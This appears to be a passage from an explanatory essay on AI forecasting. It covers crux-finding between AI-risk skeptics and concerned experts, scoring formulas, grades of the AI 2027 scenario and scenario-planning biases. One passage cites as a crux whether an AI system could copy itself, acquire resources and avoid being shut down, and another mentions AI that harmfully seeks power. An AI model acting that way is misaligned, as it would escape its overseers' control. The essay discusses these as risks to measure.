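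Quartiles show how far apart people are but not why, so Karger and colleagues asked for written reasons in the main study and sorted them using a language model and human checks. Economists most often explained their modest growth forecasts by slow and uneven adoption, citing electricity, cars and personal computers as precedents. Others mentioned trade wars, an ageing population, or shortages of energy and chips. Some thought that rapid AI progress could reduce growth, through social unrest or a mass exit from work. Someone who expects firms to adopt AI slowly and someone who expects unrest may give the same number, but a year of fast adoption should change only the first person's forecast.

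The written answers also help check whether people understood a question in the same way. The rapid scenario combines progress in office work, research and robotics, so two people could imagine different kinds of AI. Most respondents who departed from the description assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. Because they erred in the same direction, this misreading probably explains little of their disagreement.

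### Skeptics and concerned experts look for cruxes

A survey can show where people disagree, but its respondents never have to answer each other. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* and in a 2025 *Risk Analysis* article, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

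The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Eleven "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, thought this very unlikely. Most of the eleven "concerned" participants, who were AI safety and generalist researchers, gave it a substantial probability.

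Over eight weeks, the participants debated online and met in pairs on moderated video calls, where each summarised the other's view. The skeptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the concerned group 31. Participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, most of which would have an answer by 2030. The organisers turned 33 of them into quick forecasting questions, and participants studied four in more depth.

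The two groups' views barely converged. The skeptics' median forecast went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's went from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them credited the policy response to AI after GPT-4's release rather than the skeptics' arguments.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain this, because both groups summarised the other side's arguments well. The 2022 tournament had ended the same way, as Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. Researchers in other fields also tend to hold on to their views. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in such projects reported some change of belief, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated.

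### Two scores for a crux

Rosenberg and colleagues ranked the cruxes with two scores. The value of information (VOI) measures how much one person expects to learn from the answer to a question. The value of discrimination (VOD) measures how much the answer is likely to reduce or increase the disagreement between two people.

Let $p$ be someone's probability of catastrophe and $c$ the probability that they give the crux. Let $p^+$ be their probability of catastrophe if the crux happens and $p^-$ if it does not. Participants gave the first three numbers, and the organisers worked out the fourth:

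$$p^-=\frac{p-c\,p^+}{1-c}$$

This formula for VOI matches the report's published examples:

$$\mathrm{VOI}=c\,D(p^+,p)+(1-c)\,D(p^-,p)$$

$$D(q,p)=q\log_2\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\log_2\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a new probability $q$ is from an old one $p$. It is zero when the two are equal. VOI is highest when we learn directly whether the catastrophe happens.

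In one of the report's examples, a concerned person gives an outcome a 25% chance and a crux a 20% chance. Their forecast for the outcome would fall to 6.2% if the crux happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. The crux's value of information is 0.042 bits, about 5% of the 0.811 bits that knowing the outcome itself would provide. At least half of each group had a question that scored 5–10% or better on this measure.

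For two people, A and B, a formula for VOD that is consistent with the published results is

$$\mathrm{VOD}=|p_A-p_B|-\left[c\,|p_A^+-p_B^+|+(1-c)\,|p_A^--p_B^-|\right]$$

Here $c$ is a single probability used for both people, such as the average of their own probabilities. A positive score means they should expect to disagree less once they know the answer, and a negative score means they should expect to disagree more.

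In an invented example, a concerned person is at 25% and a skeptic at 1%, a gap of 24 points. The concerned person gives a crux a 50% chance and would move to 35% if it happened and 15% if not. The skeptic gives it a 10% chance and would move to 5.5% if it happened and 0.5% if not. With $c$ at 30%, the expected gap is 0.3 × 29.5 + 0.7 × 14.5 = 19 points, so the VOD is 24 − 19 = 5 points.

All of this gain comes from their disagreement about how likely the crux is. A consistent forecaster's possible future beliefs must average out to their current belief. If both people give a crux the same probability, they can't expect it to narrow the gap between their forecasts unless one of the answers would make the skeptic more worried than the other person. A question can therefore have a high VOI for both people and a VOD of zero.

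One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would reduce the median pair's expected gap from 22.7 points to 21.5, about 5%. The skeptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would worry them. The concerned group would be reassured if years of progress passed without one.

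Otherwise, the two groups mostly had different cruxes. The concerned group's best questions were about alignment, while the skeptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that harmfully seek power. A highly informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. AI's near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities were surprisingly weak cruxes.

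### Why near-term cruxes explain so little

The 5% score is low partly because a forecaster's current probability limits how much they can expect it to rise. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance cannot consistently think they are more than 10% likely to raise that above 1% later. The organisers also never asked for forecasts that assumed several cruxes at once, so it is unclear whether ten cruxes would together explain much more of the disagreement than one, or overlap and add almost nothing.

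The main reason is probably that the two groups disagree about later events. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force that determines the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450.

The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The concerned group gave a 40% chance of at least one severe outcome from AI, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or very low well-being, and the skeptics gave 30%. As with the economists, most of the disagreement remained even though both groups expected capable AI to arrive. The study had only 11 people on each side, chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show how common either view is.

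Past accuracy does not yet show which side to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts did about equally well overall on 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had answers by mid-2025. Even if one group had done clearly better on these questions, its forecasts for 2100 might not have been more accurate.

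### Can a language model name its own cruxes?

Finding cruxes took the 22 participants hundreds of hours, and a language model might do it faster. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can predict what their own forecasts will disagree about.

The researchers had models forecast 59 college basketball games nine times each and 15 events from Metaculus about 30 times each. A program compared the forecasts for each game or event in pairs and extracted the cruxes, the factual questions on which the two forecasts took different sides. A model that had not seen the forecasts also predicted the cruxes. The researchers then mixed the two lists, grouped cruxes with the same meaning, and counted how many groups contained cruxes from both lists. As a baseline, they shuffled the labels that showed which list each crux came from.

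| Cruxes compared with those from many forecasts | Overlap | Shuffled baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Basketball, predicted in advance | 13.4% | 39.2% |
| Metaculus, predicted in advance | 39.9% | 70.9% |
| Basketball, taken from one forecast | 18.8% | 25.1% |
| Metaculus, taken from one forecast | 48.5% | 44.0% |

The predictions did worse than the shuffle, which means the predicted and actual cruxes were mostly about different things. For a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, the model predicted that free throws might be decisive, but its forecasts disagreed about matters such as how many turnovers Iowa State had forced in an earlier game. Asking for more specific cruxes reduced the gap by about a third, but only by lowering the shuffled baseline. Reading a single finished forecast worked better, though in basketball it still missed many cruxes.

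The Metaculus comparison was somewhat unfair, because only the forecasts could draw on web searches. In basketball, however, the predicting model saw every report the forecasts used. The test counted every crux equally, so the models may have missed mostly unimportant ones. It also used mainly small models and short-term questions. Stronger models may do better, especially on questions about the long-term future of AI.

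For simulated expert panels, the result suggests that it is better to generate many separate forecasts and compare their reasons than to ask for a list of cruxes. This works only if the forecasts differ, and thousands of GPT-4o personas gave nearly identical ones.

Participants in the adversarial collaboration had much the same task as these models, since they had to predict what would change their minds. Most of the collaboration's questions will have answers by 2030. The institute could then ask the same 22 people for new forecasts and check whether those forecasts had changed as they predicted in 2023.

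## How reliable scenario methods have been

Some AI scenarios are now old enough to check against events, but a scenario's accuracy doesn't show whether using it improved anyone's judgement or decisions. A company that prepares for an oil shock because of a scenario benefits even if the shock has a different cause from the one it described. An accurate scenario can also do harm if it stops people from considering other futures. Checking for accuracy is fairest when a scenario was meant to be accurate, as *AI 2027* was.

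### What Kokotajlo got right in 2021

Daniel Kokotajlo published an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It goes through the coming years one at a time, and several of its details are easy to check:

| In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|
| In 2022, chatbots are fun to talk to but erratic | OpenAI released ChatGPT that November |
| The United States restricts exports of AI chips | Sweeping controls began in October 2022 |
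| By 2024, the largest training run uses about $5\times10^{25}$ operations | Leading runs of 2023 and 2024 were roughly this size |
| In 2025, AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts | Meta's Cicero came close in November 2022 |
| By 2026, AI propaganda and censorship have split the internet into rival territories | AI propaganda had much less effect |

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes the scenario as a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the four years after it appeared. One of Kokotajlo's coauthors on *AI 2027* made that judgment, but the table mostly supports it. The scenario's clearest miss was about society rather than technology. Kokotajlo has acknowledged that AI propaganda was less effective than he had feared.

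One successful scenario is limited evidence that the method is reliable. Many people wrote about the future of AI around 2021, and readers still discuss this piece because its predictions did well.

### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is a better test, because its writers filled it with numbers and have graded them twice. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. These are some of the results:

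| Prediction for 2025 | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June | October |
| Leading company's lead over its American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The 65% figure depends on how the team combined the results. Seven of the 15 graded predictions were about compute, which grew mostly on schedule. Counting all 15 equally gives an average of 75% and a median of 84%. The team averaged by category instead, because it thought compute was less informative about AI progress than its share of the list would suggest.

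An error in a graph published by the *AI 2027* team affected another grade. METR's 80% time horizon grew at only 66% of the pace shown in that graph, but at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the team's timelines model.

The overall score can also hide a low score on the component that matters most. In *AI 2027*, nearly everything dramatic follows from AI speeding up AI research. A post in the newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that this speed-up had scored only 17%. Five components average 65% if they all score 65%, or if four score 77% and one scores 17%, but the second result is much worse for the scenario if the low score belongs to the step the rest of the story depends on.

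Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland replied in the comments that the 17% did not mean AI's contribution to research had grown at 17% of the expected speed. They had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025, but had graded progress against the old estimate. In an invented example, forecasters think AI makes research 20% faster today and predict 80% a year from now. They later decide that the starting figure was really 7.5% and that AI now makes research 30% faster. The benefit has quadrupled, as they predicted, but going from 20% to 30% covers only 10 of the predicted 60 percentage points, so the grade is 17%.

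In this example, research is about eight and a half months behind schedule and growing at the expected rate. The error is much smaller than the grade suggests, but the forecasters were still wrong about the present. The correction also relies on their own revised estimate. Lifland called the speed-up an educated guess, since nobody can observe it directly, so the most important part of the scenario is also among the hardest to grade.

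The same comments contain a second example of an average that combined very different scores. The post had scored revenue at 80%, but Lifland explained that this was the average for revenue and company valuation. Valuation had scored 44%, so revenue must have scored about 116%. A few months later, he thought valuation was about on schedule too.

In August 2026, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* raised the overall grade to 70–90%. The two grades are not strictly comparable, because the team had removed some older predictions, including the one about SWE-bench. The early-2026 chapter, on automated coding, held up well, but the mid-2026 chapter did not, because China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort. The largest numerical error was in predicting how prominent AI would be in public opinion.

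But *AI 2027* underestimated revenue. Todd notes that its leading company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion. In both of his scenarios, then, Kokotajlo predicted the technology and the industry better than he predicted how the public and governments would respond.

Kokotajlo now uses the grade as a forecasting method. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. He finds it reassuring that he gets similar dates by extrapolating time horizons, coding speed-ups and revenue. He describes those three methods as independent, but he chose the inputs for all of them, and the update says its authors may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Agreement among his four methods is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among four forecasters who disagree about other things.

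A forecast with good premises can also get the date wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model with correctly predicting that more compute would drive AI progress, but judges its headline date about 20 years too late. Scoring the model only on its date would miss its useful account of what drives progress.

### Accurate about 2025, divided about 2030

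A survey of 421 forecasters at the end of 2024 gives a broader picture. They were mostly early in their careers and unusually worried about AI, and half of them expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results:

| Measure | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
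| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Part of the revenue error came from the survey itself, which gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which would still have produced at most $19.2 billion from the correct figure.

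Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate in their forecasts for 2025 as those who expected it later. Someone may expect it later because they expect slow progress on benchmarks, or because they expect fast progress but think benchmarks are a poor measure of real work. The 2025 results could count against the first reason but not the second. The accuracy of one year's forecasts therefore did little to show which group was right about the long term.

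### Has AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem?

The answer to a forecasting question can also depend on the question's exact wording. In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel estimated the chance that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven math problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a median of 60% for 2040. A quarter of the experts gave less than 30%, and another quarter gave more than 81%.

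On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. He found it by working with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and two independent groups confirmed it the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026). OpenAI had released a solution to another of the seven problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations, in September, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026).

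The panel's question is still open. In *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Reynolds interviewed Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who had read the question's rules. A problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute accepts the solution, which requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. AI's part counts as substantial assistance only if five specialists judge it original, important and unlikely to have been possible without AI.

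The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2018) lets only the institute award the prize or interpret the rules. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the institute's president says the rules date from a "pre-AI era", and that the institute has not decided whether Alpöge will receive the prize.

The panel also gave forecasts for 2027 and 2030. The 2027 version will almost certainly resolve as "no", since the two-year wait required a solution by the end of 2025. Mayland gave it 2% for this reason. The median expert gave 10%, which was too high for the question as written. Most readers would think the question meant whether AI could do the mathematics by then, and for that 10% was much too low.

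Low forecasts for 2030 had at least two explanations. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that some experts doubted that current AI could make deep conceptual breakthroughs, while others thought the prize rules made 2030 almost impossible whatever AI could do. Two people could both have answered 10%, one for each reason. The Riemann proof refutes the first reason but barely affects the second.

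The wait matters much less for 2040, so a forecast below 30% for that date mostly reflected doubt about AI's ability, and that doubt was mistaken. One event cannot show that someone's probabilities are badly calibrated, because things with a 30% chance sometimes happen. But if the Clay Institute accepts either solution by 2040, the usual squared-error score, where lower is better, will be $(1-0.3)^2=0.49$ for a forecast of 30%, compared with 0.16 for 60% and 0.04 for 81%.

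Many researchers were also doubtful. According to Todd, the median researcher in AI Impacts' survey from December 2024 expected AI to need until about 2054 to solve a problem of this kind.

### How stories distort probabilities

Scenarios can also make judgement worse, because an added detail makes a story less probable but often more convincing. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this conjunction effect in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In one experiment, they questioned attendees at a 1982 forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would then break off. The first group's average estimate was 0.14% and the second group's was 0.47%, although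 a break following an invasion cannot be more likely than a break for any reason.

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock describes a related problem among political experts. He had them work through scenarios in which, for example, Canada broke up or stayed together. Imagining each scenario in detail made it seem more likely, and the experts' probabilities for mutually exclusive futures then added up to well over 100%. Open-minded experts, who had been the better forecasters in his other studies, were more susceptible than those with one big theory, apparently because they could find something plausible in every scenario.

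Reading a set of scenarios before estimating probabilities can seriously inflate the estimates. Suppose an official gives a 30% chance to any major disruption from AI. After reading three vivid accounts of different disruptions, the official gives each one 20%, or 60% in total, despite having learned nothing new about AI. Making the official divide 100% among all the possibilities, including "none of these", exposes the inflation but doesn't remove the bias, because the futures described in the scenarios may still get too large a share.

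### Evidence that scenarios help

The main argument for scenarios is that they expose assumptions people did not know they had. Every strategy suits some future, even if nobody has written it down, and Rafael Ramírez and other scenario planners at the University of Oxford call the one behind an organisation's current plans its "ghost scenario". The planners work out what would have to be true for the present strategy to succeed, then compare this with scenarios built on other assumptions. The British health planners whose three AI scenarios all featured rapid adoption may have had a ghost scenario.

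Planning with scenarios doesn't require anyone to believe the alternatives, so the bias that Tetlock found should matter less. But the evidence that the method works is mostly cases where managers found it useful. These cases rarely include a comparison with a similar organisation that planned without scenarios, and consultants have little reason to publish failures.

Experiments provide some support for scenario methods. Paul Schoemaker reported in 1993 that building several scenarios led business students to widen their ranges for uncertain quantities, which is usually an improvement because most people's ranges are too narrow. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2015) studied practitioners who judged long-term investments before and after using scenarios. The practitioners tended to judge an investment more favorably after a scenario in which it did well and less favorably after one in which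 it did badly. Those who used several scenarios also came to prefer more flexible investments.

These results are compatible with Tetlock's. A single scenario shifts people towards the future it describes, whereas a set of contrasting scenarios can make them hedge. Neither experiment shows that the resulting decisions turned out better. Establishing that would take many decisions and many years.

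### The dispute over "Europe 2031"

*Europe 2031* uses a single vivid scenario to make a political case. Its writers, who include investors, AI researchers and think-tank staff, describe a Europe that fails to secure its own position in AI. By 2031, its only options are to become an American protectorate, turn to China or fade into irrelevance. They recommend building data centres on a wartime scale with American cloud companies, in return for guaranteed access to the best models.

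In July 2026, Frederike, a critic who shares the writers' sense of urgency, objected that the story buries most of its assumptions. It assumes that AI will rival the industrial revolution within years, that the best models will stay far ahead of cheaper ones, that Washington and Beijing will ban open models, and that Washington would withdraw access to American models. If there were five such assumptions, each independent and 80% likely, all five would hold only about a third of the time ($0.8^5\approx0.33$).

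The recommendation that Europe have 15% of the world's AI compute by 2031 sounds modest. Frederike translates this into 55 GW of capacity, compared with about 2 GW today. Running continuously, that capacity would use about 480 TWh a year, more than all of Germany used in 2024. The 55 GW figure assumes that global demand for this type of compute grows tenfold in five years. If demand and the power it needs grew only threefold, the same 15% would come to about 16.5 GW. People who endorse the percentage may be agreeing to very different building programmes.

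Frederike also describes a new consensus in closed-door meetings that Europe needs access to the most advanced models at any cost, but says that after nearly every meeting someone quietly asked for a fuller explanation. This is one critic's account of private conversations, so it cannot show how many people had doubts.

The most important objection is that *Europe 2031* dramatises the consequences of doing nothing but leaves out the consequences of acting on a false premise. Europe could spend billions, deepen its dependence on three American companies and find that the demand never came. A second story about that outcome would have let readers compare the two mistakes.

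There is still a good case for writing such stories. Lifland told AXRP that working out the details produces specific hypotheses, which are valuable even when a particular one is unlikely. Kokotajlo and colleagues made their scenario as concrete and quantitative as they could, invited people to argue against it, and planned to award thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternatives. Critics of *AI 2027* could find mistakes in its timelines model because the team had published the model. Similarly, Frederike could calculate electricity use because *Europe 2031* includes a number for compute.

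This defence works only if critics do the checking and readers hear about it. A policymaker who attends one meeting will probably remember the story and not the later correction. Writers who want the benefits of detail should therefore list their assumptions beside the story, so that readers see them before the story persuades them.

### Indicators and triggers

Listing assumptions also makes it possible to check them as events unfold. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project named several measures it would follow and gave the values that would match *AI 2027* at the end of the year:

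| Indicator | On the *AI 2027* path by the end of 2026 | Recent value |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $55 billion | About $65 billion in September |
| Length of coding task AI completes 80% of the time | About three working weeks | About three hours in April |
| Speed-up of AI software research | 1.9-fold | No direct measurement |

Revenue is ahead of the scenario, but task length was far behind, so supporters and critics can each cite evidence for their view. Task length would have to double more than five times in eight months to get from three hours to three working weeks by December. If it doubled every four months, it would reach only about 12 hours. The team did not say in advance what combination of results would make it abandon the scenario, and it expected that even at the end of 2026 nobody could be very confident whether the takeoff would begin in 2027.

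A trigger for revision specifies in advance what to do if a particular result occurs by a particular date. *Situational Awareness, a two-year scorecard* (2026) comes close to providing such triggers. It grades the main predictions of a 2024 essay that forecast AGI by 2027, finding three on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to judge, and states what evidence would reverse each verdict. To turn these into triggers, a planner would need to add what to do when that evidence arrives.

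The best indicators are those on which worldviews disagree. Suppose a planner thinks a scaling maximalist and an economic skeptic are equally likely to be right. The maximalist gives a 90% chance that AI will pass some new benchmark next year, and the skeptic gives 80%. If AI passes, the planner's confidence in the maximalist should rise only to

$$\frac{0.9}{0.9+0.8}\approx53\%$$

If they instead give probabilities of 80% and 20% that most large firms will have reorganised a major department around AI by the end of 2028, a "yes" would raise it to 80%. The second indicator takes longer to resolve and costs more to measure, but it bears directly on their disagreement.

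The trigger for the power plan in which one government builds 46 GW for AI might be that the second half goes ahead only if customers' spending on AI has tripled by a given date. The number is arbitrary, but people who disagree about AI can negotiate it before they know whether it will be reached. Someone outside the team that wrote the scenario should then check the result, since the *AI 2027* grades depended heavily on which predictions counted and which starting estimate the grader used.
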